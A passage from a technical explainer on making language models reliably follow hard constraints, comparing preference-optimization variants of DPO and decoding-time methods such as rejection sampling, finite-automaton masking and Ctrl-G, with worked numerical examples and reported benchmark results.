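| ARC (correctness) | 58% | 0.72 | about 0.61 |
| Math-Calc (correctness) | 56% | 0.80 | about 0.50 |
| TL;DR (length) | 58% | 0.59 | about 0.43 |

The ratio correctly indicated that intervention was needed in all five cases, but in four of them the weight based on it was too high to stop the drift. A sixth dataset had a ratio of at least 1 and showed almost no drift, but it was an easy case because only 2.5% of its pairs conflicted. Liu and Yan did not test a dataset like the example above, where most pairs conflict but the ratio is over 1.

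### What the correction achieved

Their method, Conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO), lowers the weights of conflict pairs until their average equals the ratio, and it lowers them most for the most severe conflicts. In the example with equal gaps, an average weight of 0.67 makes the 60% share of conflict pairs count as 40%, which balances the matching pairs. CoDPO also adds an adjustment to each margin so that training pushes less on conflict pairs and more on matching ones. It strengthens the adjustment if the estimated cost rises during training.

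On HelpSteer2, Liu and Yan report that CoDPO reduced the drift in length from 59 extra characters to 19. The average probability of the chosen answer, relative to the rejected one, rose from 0.57 to 0.64. On GSM8K, CoDPO reduced the increase in the probability of a wrong answer from 12.9 to 8.2 percentage points. The reductions on ARC and Math-Calc were about 1 point or less. In all four models, the answer length or the probability of a wrong answer was still higher than before training.

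The size of these gains is uncertain because plain DPO's drift differs between experiments. In the test of different weights, the drift was 20 characters on HelpSteer2 and 5.9 points on GSM8K, even though the probabilities of the chosen answers were the same as in the main comparison. Compared with those figures, CoDPO would have had almost no effect on length and would have increased the drift on GSM8K.

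Neither measure gives the rate of full compliance. Liu and Yan calculate the expected cost from the relative probabilities the model assigns to the two answers in each training pair, not from new answers. A high probability for the chosen answer is not always good, because the chosen answer in a GSM8K conflict pair is wrong.

For a hard constraint, removing the conflict pairs may therefore be better than reducing their weight. In the GSM8K pairs that remain, the chosen answer is more detailed and no less likely to be correct. When Liu and Yan trained on those pairs alone, the average probability of a wrong answer fell from 36.3% to 22.5%, whereas plain DPO raised it to 42.2%. Filtering also raised the probability of chosen answers less than plain DPO did, which they count as a drawback, but part of plain DPO's gain came from preferring detailed answers that were wrong.

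## What can be added so that training fixes a level as well as an order?

Researchers have changed the DPO loss in several ways so that it depends on how probable the answers are, as well as on the gap between them. The three models in the earlier example make these changes easy to compare. All three have the same DPO loss, but compliance went from 1% to 2% in Model 1, to 0.5% in Model 2 and to 69% in Model 3. A loss that fixes a useful level should be lowest for Model 3 and highest for Model 2.

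### Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer

The simplest repair, which He and colleagues also used, adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use this version in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*:

combined loss = DPO loss − α × log π(chosen) / (length of the chosen answer in tokens)

The setting α controls the weight of the SFT term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the combination RPO and shows how to switch it on in TRL, a library for training language models.

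For a ten-token sentence with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the combined loss starts at 1.15. It is 0.95 for Model 1, 1.08 for Model 2 and 0.59 for Model 3, so it ranks the models by compliance. But Model 2's loss is still below the starting value, even though its compliance has halved. The wider margin lowers the loss by more than the drop in the chosen answer's probability raises it.

Pang and colleagues tested the combination on Llama-2-70B-Chat with school maths (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition maths (MATH). The model wrote 20 or 30 solutions to each training problem, and each pair contained one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. The table gives test accuracy. Every trained model except the one in the last row learned from the first round of solutions.

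| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term, three or four rounds | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

After one round, the combined loss beat SFT on the same chosen solutions by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC-Challenge, but by only 0.9 points on MATH, or about 45 of 5,000 problems. Training on the chosen solutions alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of right ones, while the combined loss made right solutions more probable and wrong ones less probable. Pang and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the gains.

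In later rounds, the latest model wrote new solutions for the next set of pairs. On GSM8K, a second round raised accuracy to 78.0%, while doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised it only to 74.8%. Pang and colleagues did not run several rounds of SFT, so the last row of the table has no matching SFT result.

DPO on its own did worse than SFT on both maths tests, even when it started from the SFT model. On GSM8K, the right solutions also lost probability (likelihood displacement). On MATH, their probability rose slightly but accuracy still fell, so displacement cannot fully explain the results. *AIPO* (2024) describes a variant of DPO that kept improving while both chosen and rejected answers lost probability. It still adds an SFT term, because rapid changes in a model's outputs may make training unstable.

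Pang and colleagues trained their model on solutions that it had generated nearly all of itself, so both answers in a pair were already fairly probable. They say it is unclear whether the SFT term is necessary when the answers come from elsewhere, as Mahesh's template sentences did.

### Can the SFT term take over?

Cho and colleagues object that an SFT term strong enough to correct DPO will dominate the training. In the combined gradient, the upward push on the chosen answer has the weight

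β × σ(−β × margin) + α

With β = 0.1, the first part starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows, while α stays fixed. At α = 1, the SFT term is therefore 20 times as strong at the start, and its share keeps rising. Cho and colleagues warn that this can pull the model far from the reference model and cause overfitting. They plotted the loss for a single pair at four values of α. At 0.01 and 0.1, DPO's original problem remained. At 1, the loss favoured sensible changes, and at 10, a large departure from the reference model.

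This calculation ignores the fact that Pang and colleagues' loss divides the SFT term by length. For a 200-token solution, that division cuts the SFT weight from 1 to 0.005, a tenth of the preference term's starting weight, and the SFT weight would become the larger of the two only when the margin reached about 29. For a ten-token sentence about a nurse, the SFT weight is 0.1, twice the preference term's starting weight. The objection is therefore much stronger for short answers. Pang and colleagues' results also show that the preference term mattered, because otherwise the combined loss would have scored about the same as SFT.

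Dividing by length can also make the SFT term too weak for long answers. In the earlier numerical example of displacement, the term would need a weight of at least 0.025 to stop the chosen answer from losing probability on the first step. With α = 1, only answers of 40 tokens or fewer get that much weight.

For a hard constraint, a dominant SFT term can be acceptable. A model that rarely complies has to move far from the reference model anyway, and if the chosen answers are varied and all comply, moving towards them is the goal.

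### Penalising a fall in the chosen answer's probability

Other losses use the reference model to set a floor. DPO-Positive, as Cho and colleagues describe it, subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen answer has become less probable than it was under the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β × margin − λβ × max(0, log( ref(chosen) / π(chosen) )) )

The penalty is zero for Models 1 and 3, so their loss remains 0.55. Model 2's loss depends on λ. At λ = 5, it rises to 0.72, which is worse than at the start of training. Below about λ = 4.3, the wider margin outweighs the penalty, and Model 2's loss is still lower than at the start.

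Cho and colleagues argue that DPO-Positive doesn't solve the problem, because a model can still reach a very low loss by making the rejected answer extremely unlikely. In the nurse example, a model could leave "both" at 1% and cut "A only" to 0.001%. The loss would fall to 0.34 and the penalty would be zero, but compliance would not have changed.

Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much a model can gain by lowering the rejected answer. It replaces π(rejected) in the loss with a mixture:

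λ × π(rejected) + (1 − λ) × ref(rejected)

The mixture never falls below (1 − λ) times the reference probability. Once the rejected answer reaches that floor, the loss can fall further only if the chosen answer becomes more probable. Cho and colleagues prove that with a single pair, the loss is lowest when the chosen answer has probability 1. They also prove that if every step lowers the loss, the chosen answer keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability. Their proofs do not cover several pairs for the same prompt, where different chosen answers would compete for probability.

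Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) add a separate term in *MDPO*, a method for models that answer questions about images:

anchor loss = −log σ( β × log( π(chosen) / ref(chosen) ) − δ )

By default δ is zero. The term falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable, and it keeps falling after that probability passes the reference model's. A wide enough margin can compensate for a drop in the chosen answer's probability, so the term does not set a strict floor. At the start of training, adding it to DPO doubles the upward push on the chosen answer's probability.

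*MDPO* also trains on pairs that keep the question and answer the same but replace the image with a cropped version. Most of the improvement came from these pairs. With Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model, standard DPO scored 2.28 out of 6 on MMHalBench, which tests whether answers describe things that are not in the image. Adding only the anchor raised the score to 2.36, adding only the image pairs raised it to 2.50, and adding both raised it to 2.96. Extra anchors that pushed the rejected answers below their reference probability gave no clear benefit.

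### Anchored Preference Optimization

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the chosen answer should not always become more probable. If it scores 8 out of 10 and the model usually writes answers that score 9, imitating it makes the model worse. They therefore propose two losses, APO-zero and APO-down. With r for DPO's implicit reward, β × log(π/ref), these are:

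APO-zero = σ( r(rejected) ) − σ( r(chosen) )

APO-down = σ( r(chosen) ) − σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. APO-down is designed to lower both, the rejected answer's more. APO-zero is intended for when the chosen answers are better than what the model usually writes, and APO-down for when they are worse.

The table shows each loss applied to the nurse pair, with β = 0.1, λ = 5 for DPO-Positive and λ = 0.5 for Bounded-DPO. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

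| | Start | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 69% |
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| DPO with the *MDPO* anchor | 1.39 | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.075 | −0.074 | −0.073 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.057 | −0.092 | 0.030 |

APO-zero barely distinguishes the three models. Near zero, σ is almost a straight line, so the loss is close to −β × margin / 4, which again depends only on the margin. The anchoring matters only after the rewards have moved far from zero. By then the push on the rejected answer has faded, while the push on the chosen answer continues if its reward is still small. But that push also fades when it is needed most, after the chosen answer has lost a lot of probability.

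For a hard constraint, the rule usually selects APO-zero, because the chosen answers comply and the model rarely does. APO-down would favour Model 2, which has the lowest compliance. But "better" is ambiguous when a compliant template sentence is clumsier than the model's own writing. The rule assumes a single scale of quality, but a developer may judge answers on both compliance and style.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the percentage-point change in the model's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

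| Where the pairs came from | SFT on chosen answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, mostly weaker | −1.95 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
| Two of the model's own answers | 0.65 | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 |
| The model's answer and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 0.65 | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 |
| The model's answer and a new one by GPT-4-turbo | 2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

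The rule picked the best loss for the first three sets but failed on the last. In that set, the chosen answers were better than the model's, but every preference loss lowered the score, while SFT raised it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between the two answers in each pair, which the revisions mostly avoid.

The 7.65-point gain is probably an overestimate. For each figure, the researchers picked the best of 18 checkpoints by its score on the same benchmark. On a later version of MixEval-Hard, the revision pairs raised the score by 5.95 points with APO-zero and 5.05 with DPO, so APO-zero's lead over DPO shrank from about 7 points to about 1.

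Despite its name, *ADPO* (Anchored Direct Preference Optimization; Wang, 2025) doesn't fix a level, because adding the same amount to the log-probabilities of all the answers in a group leaves its loss unchanged. Wang uses "anchor" to mean the reference model, and presents this property of the loss as an advantage because it cancels biases shared by the whole group.

### Why a more probable chosen answer is not enough

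None of the losses above directly penalises a partial success that the pairs leave out. Suppose every pair sets "both" against "A only", and training produces this model:

| The sentence contains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1% | 2% |
| A only | 9% | 0.5% |
| B only | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 80% | 7.5% |

The chosen answer's probability has doubled, and the rejected answer's has fallen to an eighteenth of what it was. This model's margin of 3.6 is wider than Model 1's, and its SFT term is the same. DPO with an SFT term, DPO-Positive and the *MDPO* anchor therefore all give it a lower loss than Model 1, although 90% of its outputs fail because they lack an agentic word.

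An SFT term indirectly lowers the probability of "B only", because probabilities must sum to one. If the chosen answers' total probability approached 100%, nothing would be left for partial successes. But a floor at the reference level requires far less than that. The gap is even larger in real text, because the chosen answer is one particular sentence. Raising its probability from one in a hundred million to one in a million would satisfy any of these anchors and leave almost all the model's outputs unaffected. The data still needs to show every kind of failure, or the SFT examples need to be varied enough for the model to learn what compliant answers have in common.

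### Comparing the pair with everything else

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* traces the missing level to a part of the DPO loss that training estimates from too few answers. If a developer could compute the DPO loss over every possible pair, it would have the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first is

−β × average of s(y) × log π(y)

where s(y) is the chance that y beats another randomly drawn answer, minus one half. This term acts on each answer's probability separately. The second term uses no preference labels. It penalises differences between answers' implicit rewards and, over all possible answers, is lowest only when the model equals the reference model.

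Standard DPO estimates both terms from the labelled pairs alone, so the second term no longer covers the other answers and the common shift in probability again goes unpenalised. The paper's method, PRO, restores the missing answers by treating all unlabelled answers as a single "hyper response". The hyper response's probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled answers, so training needs no extra sampling. With preference pairs, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with extra comparisons, scored as ties, between each labelled answer and the hyper response.

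For the nurse pair, this loss has a single best model. If the two labelled answers get half the weight in drawing comparisons and the hyper response gets the other half, the best model at β = 0.1 writes "both" 69% of the time, "A only" 0.02% and everything else 31%. At β = 1, it writes "both" only 1.7% of the time. PRO therefore fixes a level, but the settings determine that level rather than the constraint. "B only" and "neither" are part of the hyper response, so the loss treats them as neutral rather than as failures. Model 3, which never writes either of these, has an infinite loss.

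PRO did prevent some side effects of DPO. With Pythia-6.9B and β = 0.1, DPO's answers became much longer during training and won fewer comparisons, while the length and win rate of PRO's answers stayed roughly constant.

### Requiring a larger margin

Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, or CPO. They also compare it with Contrastive Preference Optimization, an unrelated method with the same abbreviation. Their loss subtracts an extra amount from the scaled margin:

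CPO loss = −log σ( β × margin − γ × (1/ref(chosen) + 1/ref(rejected)) )

The extra amount depends only on the reference model, so the trained model still affects the loss only through the margin. With γ = 0.25, the value Yang and colleagues used, the extra amount for the nurse pair is 27.8, and the loss is about 27.5 for all three models. CPO keeps the gradient strong for longer, which can help the trained model learn to prefer the chosen answer when the reference model favours the rejected one, but it doesn't make the chosen answer common.

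The formula as written also fails for long text. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁶ would contribute more than 10⁵⁵, and every pair would then have its full effect on training, whatever its margin. A usable version has to rescale the probabilities.

Yang and colleagues prove that with a large enough γ, the best CPO model makes the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one in every pair. Model 2 already does this, yet its compliance is 0.5%. They also derive a stricter version that requires a minimum log-probability gap for each pair, but report no experiments with it. This minimum gap is a hard constraint on how the model ranks two answers, not on what it writes.

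On AlpacaEval 2, CPO won 26.6% of length-adjusted comparisons, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 16.0% for Contrastive Preference Optimization. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, CPO won 32.6% and DPO won 28.9%. A separate test on AlpacaEval 2 varied γ and used a newer judge model. CPO won 34.0% with γ at 0.25, but only about 26% at 0.10 and 0.15. The main results used the value of γ that did best in this test, so CPO's small lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is weak evidence.

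### Labels for single answers

Labeling an answer is a more direct way to convey that it fails. KTO learns from labels that mark each answer as desirable or undesirable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe its zero point as the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model. KTO pushes a desirable answer's implicit reward above β × KL and an undesirable one's below it. Because KL is never negative, this pushes the probability of every desirable answer above what it was under the reference model.

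When a sentence must meet both A and B, a developer can label "both" as desirable and the other three outcomes as undesirable. The model then learns that "A only" fails even when the alternative is worse. This labeling also uses far more data when compliance is rare, because a strict check can rank very few sampled pairs, while KTO can learn from every sampled sentence.

The advantage comes more from having labels on every kind of failure than from the zero point. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' paired version of KTO, the losses for Models 1, 2 and 3 differ by only about 0.001, for the same reason as with APO-zero.

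D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that KTO's developers found it worked well without an initial SFT stage, while DPO benefited from one. Mahesh's DPO run skipped SFT, which is another reason not to extend his result to KTO. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also warn that an answer can be desirable for a weak model and undesirable for a stronger one. Using a program to check a rule avoids part of this problem, since an answer passes or fails regardless of the model.

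Rare compliance creates another problem, because the nurse model would produce 99 undesirable sentences for every desirable one. *Proximalized Preference Optimization* (PRO) tested almost this imbalance by removing 99% of the desirable answers from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. With settings chosen on the full data, KTO's win rate was 22.6% and that of PRO's version for single labels was 5.6%. Both models produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Increasing the weight of PRO's second term raised its win rate to 57.2%, slightly above the 53.4% it reached with all the data. Removing 99% of the undesirable answers instead did much less harm, and both methods reached about 48% without any adjustment.

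KTO does not always prevent DPO's side effects either. In the Pythia experiment at β = 0.1, the KTO-trained model's answers roughly doubled in length and its win rate fell by 6.6 points.

Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses safety labels to fix the zero point of a separate cost model. Pairs train the model to rank answers by harm, and a label on each answer trains it to tell safe from unsafe. If C is the cost, the label adds −log σ(C) to the loss for an unsafe answer and −log σ(−C) for a safe one. This pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

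The same approach would supply the pass mark that pairwise scores lack. In the earlier example, a failing nurse sentence could score 10 and a passing engineer sentence −7. If passing sentences had to score above zero and failing ones below, these scores would add about 10 and 7 to the loss. Zero would then be the threshold for every prompt, without the separate reference answers that the log-sigmoid transform needs. This fixes the level of the scores, but reinforcement learning would still have to train the language model to write passing answers. Safe RLHF's label treats safety as a single property, so a rule with several requirements would need either one label for the whole rule or one for each requirement.

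### Tests with several requirements

Most of the experiments above did not test whether a model can meet several requirements at once. Pang and colleagues checked only the final answer to each problem, *MDPO*'s benchmarks measure invented details in descriptions of images, and MixEval-Hard consists of questions with one known answer. The best evidence on the SFT term is still He and colleagues' comparison, in which the combined loss did slightly better than SFT on prompts with six or seven requirements.

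For PRO and KTO, the closest test is IFEval, which also includes prompts with only one requirement. *Proximalized Preference Optimization* reports these scores for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback:

| Training | IFEval |
|---|---|
| SFT only (the starting model) | 2.4 |
| DPO | 19.2 |
| KTO | 25.7 |
| PRO on pairs | 29.0 |
| PRO on single labels | 30.1 |

Each method that fixes a level beat DPO, by 6 to 11 points. But DPO also multiplied the odds of success by almost 10 from a very low start, using general preference pairs not built around checkable requirements. Each score is the best across several values of β, which favours every method somewhat.

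Yang and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a strict IFEval score of 35.1% after CPO, compared with 34.0% after DPO and 32.4% before training. Their starting score is less than half the 72.8% that Tülu 3 8B reached after SFT, so their test setup may differ from the usual one. CPO's gain over DPO is also small enough to be noise.

A direct test would train a model with each loss on the same near-miss pairs and count how many new answers meet every requirement. Mahesh's task would suit this well because it takes little compute and is easy to score. KTO could use the same 1,500 sentences with pass/fail labels, which would show whether the labels help when the text is identical.

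## Can training guarantee that every output complies?

Training can make failures very rare, but it cannot rule them out. Mahesh's SFT models complied 99.87% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 outputs is 1 − 0.9987^1000, or about 73%. To bring that down to 1%, a model would have to comply about 99.999% of the time.

Test results cannot prove that a model never fails. One of Mahesh's three SFT runs had no failures, but if that run produced a third of the 15,000 SFT outputs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.06%. At that rate, 1,000 outputs would have a 45% chance of including at least one failure.

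Training cannot guarantee that every output complies. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which always assigns probabilities above zero. Fine-tuning, whether by DPO or SFT, can therefore make a sentence extremely unlikely but never impossible. Developers who need a guarantee have to add a safeguard that operates during text generation.

### Sampling until an output passes

The simplest addition is rejection sampling, in which a program checks each output and the model tries again after each failure. The average number of tries is 1 divided by the compliance rate. Mahesh's DPO model, which complies 4.5% of the time, would need about 22 tries per sentence, and his SFT models barely more than one. With a correct checker, all of these models would return only compliant sentences.

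*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the number of tries needed to get a passing sentence has no upper limit. The DPO model would fail 100 tries in a row about 1% of the time, while an SFT model would fail two in a row only about two times in a million. A developer who caps the number of tries therefore needs a fallback, such as an error message.

Rejection sampling from a trained model π does not give the filtered distribution g, as it does from the original model. It gives a different distribution, q, which is π restricted to compliant outputs. The theorem of Kim and colleagues behind the earlier bound on compliance is, in full,

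KL(g ‖ π) = KL(g ‖ q) − log(compliance of π)

KL(g ‖ q) measures how far the accepted outputs depart from g, and −log(compliance) measures how often attempts are rejected. Training that brings π closer to g lowers the upper bound on both.

Kim and colleagues' test with the word "amazing" shows the two extremes. The original Gemma-2B's accepted outputs match g exactly, but so few outputs pass that the waste term is 6.07. They also tried a sampler that lets the model write freely and forces "amazing" as the last token if the word has not appeared. That sampler wastes no attempts, but its divergence from g is 6.06, almost the same as the waste term it eliminates.

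### What a model that writes left to right cannot match

Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on autoregressive models, which compute the probabilities of the next token from the text so far. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not to find. Under that assumption, there is a fast model and a fast checker for which no fast autoregressive model has the distribution g.

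The proof uses a model that writes logic puzzles, each followed by a proposed solution. For example, x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 solves the puzzle "(x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x3)", and a program can confirm this quickly. The filtered distribution g contains only puzzles with correct solutions, so it gives an unsolvable puzzle probability zero. If a fast autoregressive model matched g, anyone could quickly learn whether a puzzle has a solution by checking whether the model gives it a probability above zero. Computer scientists believe no fast method can do this for all such puzzles.

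These puzzles are ANDs of ORs, like the nurse rule, but the nurse rule is easy to satisfy by using one word from each list. For simple word rules, Kim and colleagues say only that they know of no way to match g exactly with an autoregressive model and doubt that one exists.

The theorem is about matching g, which is harder than complying, and it doesn't limit how close training can get to g. An ordinary softmax model can never reproduce the zeros in g, so the proof adds something only for models that can give tokens zero probability.

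### Training first, then filtering

Kim and colleagues' own method, GUARD, trains a model to approximate g and then applies rejection sampling to it. The filter supplies the guarantee, and training reduces the number of tries. They compared three ways of getting the approximate model:

- Prompting asks the original model to meet the constraint.
- SFT trains on outputs of the original model that passed the check.
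- The distributional policy gradient (DPG), which has nothing to do with preference pairs despite its abbreviation, has the same target as SFT but samples from the model in training. It weights each compliant output by its probability under g divided by its probability under the current model.

SFT ran short of data in the "amazing" test because 800,000 draws from the original model yielded only about 1,840 passing texts. DPG gets more passing texts as the model improves. It worked best after a warm start, in which the model trained on passing texts it had written with a prompt. With the same number of draws, warm-started DPG had a higher acceptance rate than every SFT run and stayed closer to g.

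Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, which cut the average number of tries per accepted text from 435 to 2.4. After about 1,850 accepted texts, the tries saved would equal the number of samples drawn for training, not counting the computation used to update the model. In a second test, GPT-2 had to continue a sad story opening so that a classifier scored the last sentence above 0.98 for positive emotion. Training raised the acceptance rate on this test from 0.5% to 30.6%.

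Prompting also raised the acceptance rate, but it made the samples less varied. The table shows how much samples from the same method overlap in four-token phrases, so lower scores mean more variety.

| Accepted outputs from | "Amazing" | Happy ending |
|---|---|---|
| The filtered distribution | 0.057 | 0.458 |
| DPG | 0.067 | 0.469 |
| Prompting | 0.193 | 0.621 |

The prompted model tended to put "amazing" near the start of the text, while DPG spread it out much as g does. These are good results for small models and short texts. But each test had a single requirement, so the results don't show how well training approximates g when a text must meet several requirements at once.

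Rejection sampling can also use failed draws to avoid later failures. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) records every opening that cannot lead to a valid output and excludes it from later draws. The method rescales the probabilities of all remaining outputs by the same factor, so the accepted outputs still follow g exactly. To get 100 valid molecules in a chemical notation, plain rejection sampling needed 793 draws on average, while this method needed 183.

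This would help little with the nurse rule, because "The nurse was late again for" can still become compliant if the right words follow. The check therefore can't detect a failure until the sentence is nearly over. Parys and colleagues identify this as the method's main weakness. If a rule requires a particular token at position 20, each failure rules out only one of a vast number of 19-token openings.

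### Enforcing an AND with a finite automaton

Constrained decoding avoids failed drafts by controlling each token as the model writes. The usual tool is a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one token at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. For the nurse rule, treating each word as one token, four states are enough:

| Trait words so far | Next word is agentic | Next word is communal | May the sentence end here? |
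|---|---|---|---|
| None | Move to "agentic only" | Move to "communal only" | No |
| Agentic only | Stay | Move to "both" | No |
| Communal only | Move to "both" | Stay | No |
| Both | Stay | Stay | Yes |

Any other word leaves the state unchanged. "The nurse was confident and caring" moves the automaton from "none" to "agentic only" at "confident" and to "both" at "caring". To enforce OR instead, the same automaton would let the sentence end in any state except "none".

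Zhang and colleagues build such automata for Ctrl-G by intersecting one automaton per requirement. Each state of the combined automaton combines one state from each separate automaton. Two requirements with two states each give four combined states, and twelve such requirements give 4,096. Real automata have more states, because many words span several tokens and a length limit requires a count. Ctrl-G's time per token grows roughly in proportion to the automaton's size, so generation can become slow when there are many requirements.

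The simplest way to use an automaton is masking, which gives probability zero to any token that would make compliance impossible. For the nurse rule, a mask without a length limit only stops the model from ending the sentence too early, so the model could keep writing about the morning shift until it ran out of tokens. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that, to their knowledge, widely deployed systems have this problem, including the one in OpenAI's API. They fix it by working backwards from the last permitted token to find which states can still reach an accepting state in time.

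### Looking ahead

Masking guarantees that every output follows the rule, but it distorts how often each output appears. Suppose a two-word description must end in "caring". The model starts with "confident" or "late" equally often, and continues with "caring" 20% of the time after "confident" but 1% of the time after "late". If we keep only the descriptions that end in "caring", 95% of them start with "confident". A mask allows both openings and then forces "caring", so half of its descriptions are "late, caring".

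The correct calculation multiplies two numbers for each possible next token:

new probability ∝ model's probability × chance that the finished text will comply

That gives 0.5 × 0.20 for "confident" and 0.5 × 0.01 for "late", which restores the 95%. In a real language model, the second number in each product is a sum over every possible continuation, which nobody can compute. Ctrl-G estimates it with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model in which the next word depends only on one of a fixed number of hidden states, so the sum is manageable. Developers train the hidden Markov model once on samples from the language model and can then reuse it for any automaton. A poor estimate makes the text worse, but the automaton still blocks every output that breaks the rule.

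Zhang and colleagues show the difference with a sentence that had to end in "in the park". A system that only masks attached the phrase to unrelated words. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

They also tested Ctrl-G on story passages that had to contain given phrases and stay within a word-count range. Human raters, who did not know the constraints, scored the writing from 1 to 5. The table covers passages with both requirements, in which the model either continued a story or filled a gap in one.

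| Model | Continuing: complied | Continuing: quality | Filling a gap: complied | Filling a gap: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2-7B, prompted | 1% | 3.88 | 3% | 2.74 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 59% | 4.26 | 27% | 3.10 |
| TULU2-7B with Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.96 | 100% | 3.59 |

When continuing a story without constraints, Ctrl-G scored 4.13, so enforcing both requirements lowered quality only slightly. The comparison is not entirely fair to GPT-4, which is now an old model. Every system wrote 128 versions of each passage, and the researchers kept the most probable one. If they had kept a version that passed the check, GPT-4 would probably have complied far more often.

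Dang and colleagues measured how much each level of control slows generation. They generated SQL database queries and function calls, in which a model fills in a form for another program. They also ran several drafts in parallel, copying those that fit the target distribution well and dropping the others.

| Method | Function calls that complied | Time per token, relative to no control | SQL accuracy, one draft | SQL accuracy, eight drafts |
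|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 95.3% to 99.2% | 1.08 | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| Mask that counts remaining tokens | 100% | 1.10 | 59.0% | 69.0% |
| The same, with a hidden Markov model | 100% | 3.1 to 10.2 | 56.2% | 69.1% |

For strict formats like these, counting the remaining tokens guarantees compliance with little extra computation, and the hidden Markov model adds little to SQL accuracy. Look-ahead matters more when the rule leaves most of the text open, as the nurse rule does. It clearly increased overlap with reference sentences when the output had to include given keywords. Parys and colleagues also found that ordinary masking produced correct SQL queries 52.5% of the time, against 57.8% for their exact sampler, which needed only about 1.1 draws per query.

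Dang and colleagues also reduce the size of some automata by letting them be in several states at once. Their SQL automaton has about 32,000 states, whereas building the standard kind ran out of memory. This helps with rules that offer many alternatives, but the number of states still doubles with each word that must appear somewhere in the text.

Enforcement can also supply training data. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G to steer the samples a model learns from during reinforcement learning. In the nurse example, this could add balanced sentences to groups of samples that would otherwise have none. The finished model would still need a check to guarantee compliance.

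### Repairing a whole draft

Another approach, from Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck's *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024), first lets the model write a complete sentence freely. For each position, it then computes how probable every alternative token would be if the rest of the sentence stayed the same. It treats the positions as independent, so it can condition on the whole rule exactly and draw a sentence that satisfies it. For example, "The nurse was confident and decisive" might become "The nurse was confident and caring".

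Two replacements that each fit the draft may not fit together. Ahmed and colleagues therefore generate several repaired sentences, weight them by their probability under the full model and sample one according to those weights. Every result satisfies the rule, but the distribution of results approaches g only as the number of candidates grows. Scoring so many alternatives also takes a lot of computation. In their largest test, they considered only the most probable tokens and generated at most 20 new tokens.

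They applied the method to Sudoku, which combines 27 requirements because every row, column and square must contain each digit once. Llama3-8B solved every puzzle, compared with 45% for GPT-4o mini and 26% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, both older models. But a proper Sudoku has only one solution, so any grid that follows the rule and keeps the given digits is correct. By contrast, a route across a map can be valid without having the lowest total weight. In a test on finding the lowest-weight route, the method raised the share of valid routes from 76.6% to 100%, but only 78.1% of routes also had the lowest weight.

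*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) uses a similar independence for diffusion models, which fill in many positions at once over several rounds. Within a round, the model predicts each position separately, so an algorithm can sample exactly from those predictions, restricted to sequences the automaton accepts.

### The guarantee covers only the check

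All of these methods need a checker, and they guarantee only what the checker tests. Parys and colleagues wrote a grammar for the notation, and every molecule from their sampler fitted it. But standard chemistry software could read only 87% of the molecules, and 85% belonged to the intended chemical class.

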